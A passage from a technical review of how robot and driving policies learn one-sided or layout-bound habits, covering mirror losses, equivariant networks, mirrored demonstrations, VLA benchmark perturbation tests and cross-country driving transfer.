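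| Task | Return, plain PPO | Return, augmented | Gap, plain PPO | Gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −2.51 | −1.93 | 0.353 | 0.003 |
| ANYmal climbing | 15.5 | 17.5 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| ANYmal pushing a box | 16.3 | 18.4 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Cube in three fingers | 2,153 | 2,285 | 75.8 | 7.9 |

Augmentation raised the return and shrank the gap in all four tasks. In the pushing task, the plain policy usually turned the robot to push with the same two legs, while the augmented policy pushed with whichever leg was closest. The augmented climbing policy also worked on the real ANYmal, despite its uneven load and worn motors.

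### The mirror loss

Another approach leaves the data alone and penalises the network for asymmetry. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, introduced this penalty, the mirror loss, for animated characters. In the notation used above, training minimises

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + w Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − g π_θ(g sᵢ)‖²

- θ stands for the weights of the policy network.
- L_PPO is PPO's ordinary loss, which falls as the policy gets better at earning reward.
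- sᵢ is one of the states in the current batch, and the sum runs over the whole batch (20,000 states in their experiments).
- π_θ(sᵢ) is the average action the policy would take in that state.
- g π_θ(g sᵢ) is what the policy would do in the mirrored state, mirrored back for comparison.
- w sets the strength of the penalty. They used w = 4.

Suppose the policy moves the left knee to 40° in some pose but the right knee to 30° in the mirrored pose. The difference is 10°, so this joint adds 10² = 100 to the sum. With an equivariant policy, the two angles would be equal and the joint would add 0.

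The mirror penalty belongs in the loss rather than the reward. PPO's derivation assumes that changing θ changes how likely each run is, but not the reward for that run. The penalty depends directly on θ, so putting it in the reward would break that assumption. When it is in the loss, the program can calculate its gradient exactly. The penalty also gives feedback on every state, whereas measuring how evenly the character walks requires a full stride. Without the mirror loss, the characters usually developed lopsided gaits and learned more slowly, especially when running.

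The main difficulty is choosing w. Mittal and colleagues found that a larger w made policies more symmetric but slowed learning and lowered returns. They also point out that the mirror loss takes no account of which side is doing better. If the robot finds a good new action on the left, the penalty grows, and the network can reduce it by improving the right or by spoiling the left. With augmentation, both versions of an action compete on reward. (The evidence is mixed, though: Mittal and colleagues note that an earlier study of walking characters had found the mirror loss more effective than augmentation in many cases.)

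Zhen and colleagues address some of this by shrinking the weight steadily to zero over training, as w_t = w₀(1 − t/T), where t is the current step and T the last. The penalty is strongest early on, when one side's chance lead would otherwise grow, and then weakens to leave the policy free to adapt. They also penalize the critic by (V(gs) − V(s))² so that it values a state and its mirror image equally. In their simulated tasks, the shrinking weight worked better than a fixed one.

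### Networks that cannot be one-sided

A network can also be equivariant by construction, whatever its weights. The usual method is to arrange its units in pairs that trade places when the input is mirrored. In a toy version, l and r are the angles of the left and right knees, and two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, 2l + r)

h₂ = max(0, l + 2r)

If l = 3 and r = 1, then h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 5. Swapping the knees gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 7, so the units' values swap too. The output layer follows the same pattern. If the left motor receives c·h₁ + d·h₂, the right motor receives d·h₁ + c·h₂. Training can change the numbers 2, 1, c and d, but each keeps the same value in both places it appears. Larger networks work the same way, with sign changes for the joints that require them. The critic adds the two units of each pair, so its estimate doesn't change under reflection.

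Such a network can't learn to favour one side. In a perfectly symmetric task, this restriction doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because at least one optimal policy is equivariant, as Zhen and colleagues prove.

Chang and colleagues got a similar result from a network that was already lopsided. They pushed the simulated robot 30 times, alternately left and right, and counted the falls to find its stronger side. Whenever the robot tilts towards its weaker side, their controller mirrors the state, feeds it to the network, and mirrors the resulting action back. The robot then uses the skill it learned on its stronger side on both sides, without retraining.

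### Plain, augmented and equivariant on four tasks

Su and colleagues compared plain PPO, PPO with augmentation and PPO with an equivariant network, with three training runs each. Their four-legged robots learned to push open a door, dribble a football, turn while standing on two legs, and walk up a slope of 11.3° on two legs. The equivariant network earned the highest training return in all four tasks.

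The door task is the clearest test of one-sided skill because a door can open to the left or to the right. The robot succeeded if it opened the door by at least 60° and got through. Some policies were trained on both kinds of door and others on only one, but all were tested on both. The asymmetry index is the difference between the success rates on the two sides as a percentage of their average, so 0 means no difference and 200 means the robot always fails on one side.

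| Method | Doors in training | Mean success | Best run | Asymmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | One side | 43.4% ± 1.7 | 44.5% | 199.96 |
| Plain PPO | Both sides | 61.2% ± 7.6 | 69.6% | 12.25 |
| Augmented | One side | 54.4% ± 32.6 | 87.0% | 3.02 |
| Augmented | Both sides | 50.2% ± 36.5 | 75.0% | 3.77 |
| Equivariant | One side | 65.7% ± 23.2 | 88.0% | 0.98 |
| Equivariant | Both sides | 59.9% ± 17.4 | 74.7% | 1.65 |

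Plain PPO trained on one kind of door failed almost completely on the other kind. Its average success rate across both kinds was 43.4%, which implies about 87% on the kind it knew. The best equivariant run reached about the same level on both kinds, so it apparently transferred the whole skill to doors it had never seen.

The evidence that the symmetric methods raise average success is weaker. When training included both kinds of door, plain PPO had the highest mean success, and the augmented and equivariant results varied greatly between runs. The symmetric methods reliably made success equal on the two sides, but not reliably high.

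Both symmetric methods worked better when trained on only one side, which is odd. Su and colleagues attribute this to domain randomisation, which can give a simulated robot, say, a stiff left knee. Its mirrored experience then describes a robot with a stiff right knee. If training also includes experience collected directly at the mirrored door, that experience can contradict the mirrored version.

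In dribbling, the three methods were within about 1% of each other. In two-legged turning, all three followed the commanded heading about equally well, but plain PPO kept one foot in front of the other for balance. The right foot was in front in two runs and behind in the third, which is further evidence that the side is random. On the slope, plain PPO covered half as much ground as the equivariant policy in the same time.

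On real robots the differences were larger. The plain policies fell over in both of Su and colleagues' tasks, door pushing and two-legged turning, perhaps because their lopsided gaits relied on details of the simulated ground contact. An equivariant policy trained only on right-handed doors opened both left- and right-handed doors, while the augmented policy tended to use one front leg and pushed weakly. In turning, however, the augmented policy was more robust than the equivariant one, succeeding in 9 of 10 trials.

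Su and colleagues explain the reversal by what is symmetric in each task. In the door task, the door's side matters far more than small differences between the legs, so strict symmetry helps. Balancing on two legs depends heavily on the robot's own body, and a real robot has uneven mass and motors, so an augmented policy benefits because it can treat the legs slightly differently. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the policy trained only in simulation and could not have adapted to this particular robot's quirks.

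### Newer results: a salamander and two humanoids

In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested augmentation on a robot with four short legs and a flexible spine. Its policy sets how fast each leg and the spine move through their cycles, forwards or backwards. A left-right reflection swaps the left and right legs' speeds and reverses the spine's. A front-back reflection swaps the front and hind legs' speeds and reverses them, but leaves the spine's unchanged.

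The robot learned 22 gaits, including four diagonal ones that mirror each other. Augmentation raised the mean reward for the diagonal gaits from 4.57 to 6.55 and cut the variance between them from 0.79 to 0.28. Turning on the spot improved even more. The robot scored 7.10 clockwise and 12.19 counterclockwise without augmentation, and 24.10 and 23.34 with it.

Augmentation did not improve every gait. Curving backwards and clockwise, the best of the four curved gaits without augmentation, fell from 14.32 to 9.25. The average for the four rose from 10.08 to 11.12, but their scores still ranged from 9.25 to 13.58, even though these gaits are also mirror images. Augmentation can therefore leave a noticeable asymmetry and weaken the robot's best one-sided skill.

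The strongest recent result for humanoids supports a strict symmetry constraint. Nie and colleagues gave the Unitree G1 an equivariant actor and an invariant critic, and tested it in simulation and on the real robot. Their method followed speed commands up to 40% more accurately than the other methods, which included one with a mirror loss. The comparison didn't include augmentation, so it doesn't contradict the turning result from Su and colleagues.

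Ordinary training made the small EVAL-03 robot avoid foot collisions so strongly that it walked unevenly and drifted into turns. Katayama and colleagues used mirrored data at every stage of training to prevent this. They give no figures comparing robots trained with and without mirrored data, so how much it contributed to the robot's success is unknown.

### When neither side comes first

A strict constraint causes a problem when the robot stands perfectly symmetrically. The state is then its own mirror image, gs = s, so an equivariant policy that always gives the same action in the same state must satisfy

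π(s) = π(gs) = gπ(s)

The action must also be its own mirror image, so the robot can bend both knees or neither, but it can't take a first step with one foot. In the toy network, l = r = 2 gives h₁ = h₂ = 6, and both motors receive 6(c + d), whatever the trained values of c and d.

A policy that chose left or right at random with equal probability would satisfy equivariance. But policies for legged robots usually produce an average command plus random noise, and the average of "lift the left foot" and "lift the right foot" favours neither foot. The noise can break the tie during training, but engineers often switch it off for deployment, which leaves only the symmetric average.

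A real robot is never exactly symmetric, so it will rarely get stuck permanently. When its state is nearly symmetric, however, the network's commands for the two sides are almost the same, because the network's output changes smoothly with its input. Tiny sensor errors may then determine which foot moves first, or delay the first step.

Su and colleagues avoid the tie by adding a clock to the state, which shows where the robot is in its stride. Mirroring the robot also shifts the clock by half a stride, so a reading of (sin φ, cos φ) becomes (−sin φ, −cos φ). The two readings are never equal because sine and cosine are never both zero. Even when the robot stands perfectly straight, its state therefore differs from the mirrored state, and the clock determines which foot goes first.

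A clock suits walking, which has a regular rhythm, but it is less suited to a single climb onto a box. For tasks like that, Mittal and colleagues prefer augmentation, which encourages symmetry without enforcing it. The policy can then keep a slight preference for one foot, which lets it choose between the two.

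## Robot arms: moved objects, mirrored demonstrations and real mirrors

The legged robots learned by trial and error. Many robot arms learn by copying people instead, and they can pick up a different habit, reaching for the place where an object stood in the demonstrations.

To make a demonstration, a person steers the arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A network then learns to predict the movements from the images, which is called behavior cloning. A vision-language-action model also takes a written instruction. Its makers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to answer questions about images, and train it further on demonstrations. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, write the training objective as

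minimise −E[log π(a | v, ℓ)]

Here v is the camera images, ℓ is the instruction, a is the movement the person made, and E is the average over all recorded moments. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the person's movement, regardless of why they made it.

Xu and colleagues point out that the data are unbalanced because each demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the images determine the instruction, so a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same minimum loss as one that uses it. Similarly, if the bottle is always in one spot, "go to the bottle" and "go to that spot" predict the same movements.

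### LIBERO and trajectory replay

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for these models, has this weakness. It has 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore do well by trajectory replay, repeating a movement from training with little regard for where the objects are now. Most recent models succeed in more than 90% of the tests.

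Zhou and colleagues tested for replay in a task with the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It still fetched the dressing when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

They then built LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark that changes one thing at a time:

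- the color, texture or size of the objects
- the positions of the objects
- the wording of the instruction
- the task itself
- the surroundings

The position test swaps the places of two to four objects, so it is close to a reordering test carried out on a table.

Three of the models with published scores are OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters, and pi-0 and pi-0.5, two smaller models from the company Physical Intelligence. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the scores from the benchmark's leaderboard next to those of their own model, RageVLA. These are success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites:

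| Model | Appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 | 52 |
| pi-0 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 | 44 |
| pi-0.5 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 | 53 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 59 | 93 | 52 | 86 | 72 |

OpenVLA never succeeded after the objects had swapped places, although its total of 52% suggests that it copes with about half of what it meets. The appearance and wording tests change neither the layout nor the task, so replay still works there. A policy that replayed its training movements perfectly, undisturbed by new surroundings, would score 100, 0, 100, 0 and 100, for a total of 60%, which is higher than the total of any of the three older models.

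The zeros in the task column are less trustworthy than the zeros in the position column. LIBERO's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, but LIBERO-PRO changes the instruction inside the file and leaves the name the same. Unless the tester corrects for this, the robot gets the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal, so a robot that follows its instruction will fail. This is the same kind of mistake as flipping a robot's camera image without flipping its actions. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each leaderboard entry had used. They cite an independent rerun in which pi-0.5 got the new instruction and succeeded in 26% of the changed tasks rather than 1%. In the same rerun it scored 27% on position, close to the leaderboard's 21%.

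### LIBERO-Plus and the wrong groceries

A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers more kinds of change. Its 10,030 test tasks vary the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image sharpness and the object layout. Fei and colleagues left out tasks that nearly all of their baseline models could solve, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random selection. They did not test pi-0.5, so its scores here come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a newer robot model and compares it with older ones.

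| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi-0 | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 13.8 | 75.4 |
| Arm's start | 3.5 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 77.5 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 85.6 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 96.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 94.6 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 89.7 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 85.7 |
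| Total for the seven changes | 15.6 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 85.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a different training method. Small differences between totals mean little here. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of pi-0 that scored 69.4% in total instead of 53.6%, mostly because it did far better with a moved camera and a different starting pose for the arm.

The layout score is itself an average over tests that add unfamiliar objects to the scene and tests that move the object the robot has to handle. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the extra objects hardly affected several models, including pi-0, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success. The average therefore hides how much these models depended on the target being in its usual place.

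OpenVLA-OFT lost under 20 points when the wording of the instructions changed, but Fei and colleagues suspected that the model was not using the instructions at all. When they gave it a blank instruction, its success stayed about the same on the suite in which the robot puts groceries in a basket, and dropped clearly only on the suite of long tasks.

They then changed the goal and the instruction together, choosing another object already in the scene as the new target. Success dropped almost to zero. When told to fetch the butter, the robot put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. In a scene where the butter had been the training target, it fetched the butter when told to fetch the tomato sauce. The robot had therefore learned how to fetch butter, but whether it did so depended on the scene.

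The arm competently reached for, grasped and placed the wrong object, which is goal misgeneralization of the kind seen in CoinRun. The empty grasp in the salad dressing test is harder to classify, because an arm that was simply going to a place would look the same as one that tried to find the object and failed.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were not literally replaying a fixed recording. When they blacked out the whole-scene camera but not the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0 to 67.3% of tests. The models evidently use camera images to guide the hand but rely on memory for roughly where to move it.

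### Teaching the arm that objects move

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its total success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a different starting pose for the arm, which the new demonstrations did not vary, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new demonstrations didn't move the target objects either, because automatically generated demonstrations with moved targets were unreliable. As with the coin in CoinRun, varied training helped most with the features that had been varied.

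Singh and Kanjilal found a way to generate demonstrations with moved objects. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching the bottle, and describe the hand's pose in each phase relative to the object it is dealing with. Suppose that the hand is 5 cm above the bottle at some moment. If the bottle now stands elsewhere and faces another way, the program puts the hand 5 cm above its new position and turns the hand by the same angle. In symbols,

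T̃_hand = T̃_object (T_object)⁻¹ T_hand

where each T is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. The program then simulates the new movement and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This gave 132,610 training demonstrations, almost none of them with LIBERO's usual layout.

RageVLA also gets its information in a different form. A separate network finds the objects in the camera image and lists what each one is, where it is and which way it is facing. The action network receives this list along with a compact summary of the image and the instruction.

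The list allows a direct test of whether the policy acts on where things are. Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list the position of the next one and left the camera images unchanged. The arm mostly went to the positions on the altered list, and success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorized movement would have worked.

In the same tests, Singh and Kanjilal also removed the list altogether. Success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts but was only 69% in layouts with swapped objects. They see this as useful redundancy, because the policy can fall back on the image summary. But if the policy could locate the objects equally well from the summary in both kinds of layout, the two figures should be closer. It may still partly remember the usual layout and rely on it when better information is missing.

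They also ran pi-0.5 and RageVLA on tasks in which the object to be picked up stood progressively further from its usual place, with 200 attempts at each distance:

| Distance moved | pi-0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

When the object was moved 35 cm, it was out of the arm's reach in half of the attempts. In the other half, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time and pi-0.5 never did. RageVLA did worse when the object was moved along the other axis of the table, with a success rate of 49.5% at 28 cm.

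The table probably also explains why pi-0.5 scores 85.7% on the layout tests of LIBERO-Plus but only 21% on the swaps of LIBERO-PRO. The model handles clutter and small movements, but a swap can move an object all the way across the workspace and put something else in its old place.

The comparison between the two models is not quite fair, because RageVLA trained on rearranged scenes and pi-0.5 on LIBERO's original ones. Nobody has tested whether pi-0.5 would do as well with the same data, and Singh and Kanjilal didn't separate the effect of the data from that of the object list. Their results come from a single training run, all in simulation. The network that finds the objects recognizes only LIBERO's objects, and it trained on exact labels that a real robot would not have.

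### How far the gap has closed

On LIBERO-Plus, the best models have nearly caught up with the scores on the unchanged benchmark. Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues (2026), in *REKI*, present an open model with 2.4 billion parameters that scores 90.4% there and 97.5% on standard LIBERO. But a high total is still no guarantee on layout. The model in *ΔWAM* has a stated total of 87.8%, above pi-0.5, yet it manages only 58.4% on layout, against 85.7% for pi-0.5. (The stated total is also higher than its seven separate scores imply, which is about 83%.)

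Swapped positions remain much harder. RageVLA scores 59%, nearly three times the score of pi-0.5, but still fails in about two cases out of five. A version with a larger action network scored about the same, so the size of that network doesn't seem to limit performance.

A system called ASPIRE does better by having a large language model write and debug a separate program for each task, using tools for locating objects and planning movements. Singh and Kanjilal report that, with its strongest language model, ASPIRE comes close to full success on moved objects and changed tasks. The two best language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task, and the test layouts differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

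A policy can pass every test with moved objects and still have a habit tied to the object itself. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained pi-0.5 on a real arm to rotate a carrot by 90° and to move a banana back by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each. When told to rotate the banana, the arm went to the banana but moved it back instead. Over four such pairs of tasks, pi-0.5 scored 95.8% on the combinations it had practised and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Choosing the right object earned a third of the points, so pi-0.5 got little else right on the swapped combinations. A model that handles the object's location and the requested skill in separate stages scored 91.7% on them.

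### Mirroring a demonstration

None of these benchmarks mirrors the whole scene, but *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so with a real arm. It also presents a way to turn each demonstration into its mirror image.

The pictures are easy, since the program flips them left to right. The hand's pose takes more care, because it includes an orientation in three dimensions. Let x point to the right in the camera's image, y down and z away from the camera. If R is the hand's rotation and t its position, the mirrored pose is

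R* = E R E,  t* = E t

where E is the matrix that reverses x and leaves y and z alone. A hand that is 10 cm to the right, 5 cm down and 40 cm away moves to 10 cm to the left, 5 cm down and 40 cm away. A twist about the viewing direction changes from clockwise to anticlockwise, while a forward tilt about the x axis stays the same. E appears twice in the first formula because a single reflection would turn a right-handed gripper into a left-handed one, which no rotation of the real gripper could match. The second E turns it back. Whether the gripper is open or closed doesn't change.

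These formulas use the camera's own coordinates, but robots usually record poses relative to their base, and many datasets don't say where the camera was. Let C be the camera's pose and X the hand's pose, both relative to the base, with E extended to act on full poses. The mirrored pose is then

X* = C E C⁻¹ X E

Zhuang and colleagues avoid the need for C by recording each pose relative to the starting pose, as ΔX = X₀⁻¹X. Mirroring both X₀ and X and multiplying out gives

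ΔX* = (X₀*)⁻¹ X* = E ΔX E

because the camera terms cancel. The mirrored action follows the same rule. One difficulty is that the mirrored demonstration should begin from the same pose as the original, or the robot could not use it without first moving somewhere else. If the gripper starts at an angle to the mirror plane, reflection changes its orientation abruptly. They apply a fixed rotation, calculated once from the average starting orientation, to line it up.

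During training, the program replaces about half of the demonstrations in each batch with their mirror images. Most of these experiments use a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short series of movements.

### Reaching to the other side

In the real experiment, a Franka arm had to pick up a plush toy on the right and drop it in a bin on the left. Zhuang and colleagues then mirrored the arrangement by moving the objects. They tested each policy 30 times, first with no demonstrations from the new arrangement and then with five.

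| Method | Original side | Opposite side, no demonstrations | Opposite side, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Mirrored demonstrations | 86.7% | 20.0% | 83.3% |
| Equivariant network | 76.7% | 0% | 73.3% |

The first row is a plain reflection test, and the ordinary policy failed it completely. Adding five demonstrations from the other side barely helped, presumably because the rest far outnumbered them. When training also included mirrored demonstrations, the same five were enough for the policy to perform almost equally well on both sides.

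Mirroring alone was not enough on the real robot (20%, second row). The flipped pictures differ from what the camera sees on the other side, mostly because the arm's wrist sticks out on one side and flipping the picture puts it on the wrong one.

Simulation supports this explanation. In a task with a square nut and a peg, a policy given 200 demonstrations from one side succeeded 86% of the time on that side and, thanks to mirroring, 46% on the other. Blending unrelated images into the training pictures, which taught the policy to ignore irrelevant details, raised success on the other side to 79%. Starting from a vision network already trained on ordinary photographs raised it to 93%, against 95% on the original side. Moving the camera back, which brought the lopsided elbow and shoulder into view, lowered this policy's success on the other side by about 30 percentage points. Transfer was much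 weaker in a coffee-making task, where success on the other side was at most 35%.

The equivariant network did surprisingly badly without opposite-side demonstrations, since it is designed to treat both sides alike. In the simulated nut task it scored 92% on one side and 0% on the other. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the random noise that a diffusion policy adds at each step, which breaks the symmetry of any single run. This explanation seems incomplete, and some part of the system apparently wasn't equivariant in practice. Any noise value is as likely as its mirror image, so over many runs a mirrored scene should still produce mirrored movements. Adding mirrored demonstrations also raised the network's score from 0% to 54%, although a perfectly equivariant network would have nothing to learn from them.

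Mirroring also helps when the demonstrations already cover both sides, but mainly when there are few demonstrations. In a simulated task of stacking three blocks, it raised success from 19.3% to 50.7% with 50 demonstrations and from 80.7% to 91.3% with 200. In a harder version of the nut task with 500 demonstrations, success fell slightly, from 58.0% to 56.7%. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that the mirrored copies can conflict with the originals. If people usually turn the gripper clockwise to pick up a nut, the copies show it turning anticlockwise in almost the same situation.

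### Labels and instructions

The policies in MirrorDuo do a single task and need no instruction. For a model that follows instructions, flipping the pictures can make the instruction false. If the instruction is to put a cup in the left bin, the mirrored demonstration shows the arm putting it in the right bin.

Green-VLA, another vision-language-action model, deals with this by swapping "left" and "right" in the text, so each mirrored demonstration still matches its instruction.

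When fine-tuning REKI on three other benchmarks, Marrie and colleagues replace half of the samples with mirror images and label them as mirrored in the prompt. In these samples, they also reflect the robot's state and actions and, if the robot has two arms, swap them. The label lets the model learn that the usual meaning of the words, the writing on packages and the shape of the robot are all reversed in mirrored samples, without confusing these samples with unmirrored ones.

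The two methods affect a directional habit differently. With swapped words and no label, the model has to produce the mirrored movement when it sees the mirrored scene. With a label, it could in principle learn one behavior for labelled scenes and another for unlabelled ones, and a robot in use always gets the unlabelled prompt. REKI's benchmarks don't include mirrored scenes, so its scores don't measure how much of the skill carries over. Its LIBERO-Plus result doesn't measure this either, because Marrie and colleagues did not use mirroring when they fine-tuned for LIBERO.

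### What breaks the symmetry

Mirrored demonstrations can also teach a robot things that are false, most often because of the camera. If the hand starts off-center in the image, flipping the image shows it in the wrong place, so Zhuang and colleagues first shift the image to put the hand on the center line. With a camera at the side of the table, some mirrored poses may also be beyond the arm's reach. A robot with two matching arms and a camera in the middle is better suited to mirroring, since the mirrored movement of one arm could be assigned to the other, though Zhuang and colleagues haven't tested this.

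Tools and fasteners can have a handedness. An ordinary screw tightens clockwise, but a mirrored demonstration shows it tightening anticlockwise, so a robot that copied the demonstration would loosen screws instead of tightening them. Mirroring causes the same problem with bottle caps and right-handed scissors.

Mirrored writing causes problems only when the robot needs to read it. A flipped label on a bottle of salad dressing is still a patch of color in the right place, which may be all the robot uses. But if two bottles differ only in what is written on them, the flipped pictures train the model on reversed letters it will never see on a real bottle. In all these cases, the tester should leave the demonstration out or mirror only the symmetric part of the task, such as carrying the screwdriver to the screw.

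### A real mirror in the scene

Placing a physical mirror next to the robot leaves the real objects where they were, so an arm that always reaches to the right would still find a cup on the right. Adding a mirror would therefore test something different from reflecting the layout itself.

A mirror adds a second image of every object it reflects. A cup standing 20 cm in front of an upright mirror has a copy that appears to be 20 cm behind the glass. If the mirror lies flat on the table, each object on it appears to stand on an upside-down copy of itself. The camera may also see a reflection of the robot's arm. A robot that failed in such a scene might have misjudged where the real cup was.

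A mirror also takes up space, covers part of the background and changes the lighting. A tester could separate these effects from those of the reflections by comparing the mirror with a dull board of the same size in the same place.

A policy that blindly replayed its training movements would do equally well with or without the mirror, but it would fail if someone moved the cup. If the reflections lowered a robot's success, that would be evidence that it was using its cameras to decide where to reach.

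## Self-driving policies on the other side of the road

A tester has to build a mirrored environment for a robot arm or game character, but a self-driving car encounters one whenever its owner moves it from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Oncoming cars, the nearest curb and the turn that crosses no traffic all change sides. Streets within a country vary but share a driving side, just as CoinRun's varied levels all had the coin on the right. A policy can therefore do well across a whole country by learning "keep right" as a fixed direction.

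Driving on the left is only approximately the mirror image of driving on the right. Flipping a photograph of a Boston street turns the writing on its signs backwards, but signs in Singapore read normally. The steering wheel moves to the other side of the car, but the pedals stay in the same order. Turning rules aren't simply mirrored either. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that San Francisco lets drivers turn right on a red light and New York City doesn't. The mirror image of San Francisco's rule would let drivers in London turn left on red, which London prohibits.

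Keeping to one side also differs from the habits in the earlier sections because it is correct unless the traffic rule changes. A tester therefore has to decide whether to mirror the traffic rule as well as the scene. If the tester mirrors a Boston street along with the direction of each lane, traffic now keeps left, and the car should too. If the tester flips only the image and the car is still in Boston, it should keep right.

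On a narrow road with no markings and no other cars, the view may not show which side to drive on. A policy given only that view can't be right both in countries that drive on the left and in those that drive on the right, so it also needs to be given its location. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a policy called AnyD on human driving in 11 cities, with the name of the city as an extra input. They tested it in a simulator with some left-hand traffic and with local differences in how other drivers behaved. AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, against 0.36 for a planner that wasn't given its location. The two also had different networks and training, so location may not account for the whole gain.

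### From Singapore to Boston and back

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured how a policy performs when it switches to the other side of the road without any adaptation. They used nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives from Singapore and three US cities. For each city they studied, they trained a policy by behavior cloning on 3,200 nine-second scenes and kept 800 more for testing. The policy receives the car's speed and goal, and the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges relative to the car, but no camera images. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to move and turn. In the tests, it controlled all the moving cars in a scene.

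In one Boston scene, the policy from Singapore kept left. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and a third drifted left off the road. By the end, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal. The policy from Boston made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two cars approaching each other both drifted to their right and collided.

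Wang and colleagues picked these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes don't show how common the mistake is. The overall success rates give a better idea. A car succeeds if it gets within 2 meters of its goal in nine seconds.

| Policy trained in | Boston | Boston, mirrored | Singapore | Singapore, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.77% | not tested | 42.25% | 43.96% |
| Singapore | 36.67% | 38.20% | 55.49% | not tested |

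Mirroring the Singapore scenes makes this a reflection test, because it gives them the right-hand traffic the Boston policy learned. Mirroring raised that policy's success rate by only 1.7 percentage points, about an eighth of the gap between it and the policy trained in Singapore. In the other direction, mirroring closed about a twelfth of the gap. If the driving side were the main problem, mirroring should have closed nearly all of the gap.

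Most of the loss must therefore come from other differences between the cities, such as Singapore's narrower lanes. The Boston policy also had trouble in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right.

However, the success rate is a blunt measure of driving on the wrong side. A collision doesn't end the run, and a car that strays into the oncoming lane still succeeds if it gets back and reaches its goal. The failures are more informative. The Singapore policy failed in 63.3% of cases in Boston:

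- in 33.3% it ran out of time without a collision or leaving the road
- in 18.8% it left the road without a collision
- in 11.2% it had a collision, and in most of these it also left the road

The Boston policy failed with a collision in only 3.9% of cases in Singapore. This figure includes collisions of every kind, so head-on crashes on the wrong side of the road are a small share of the failures, though probably the most dangerous.

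### Learning the local side from a map

Wang and colleagues also present a method called NOMAD for adapting a policy to a new city without recordings of people driving there. It continues the policy's training by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the moving cars and learn from what happens to them. The simulator needs a map of the city's lanes and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density. (In these experiments, both figures came from nuPlan's recordings, although an operator could get them elsewhere.)

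A program places each car in a lane, facing the direction the lane runs, and gives it a goal further along the connected lanes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no term for driving on the left or right, but a car that crosses to the wrong side meets oncoming traffic and is likely to miss its goal, so the lane directions on the map are enough for the policy to learn the local rule.

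With such a simple reward, the cars could learn to reach their goals by driving in ways no person would. NOMAD therefore penalizes the new policy for moving away from the one that learned from people. Training maximizes

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − 0.08 · E[D(π⁰, π_θ)]

D(π⁰, π_θ) = Σₐ π⁰(a | o) log(π⁰(a | o) / π_θ(a | o))

Here J_PPO is PPO's usual objective, π⁰ is the original policy, π_θ is the new one, o is what the car observes, and E is the average over the simulated driving. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree.

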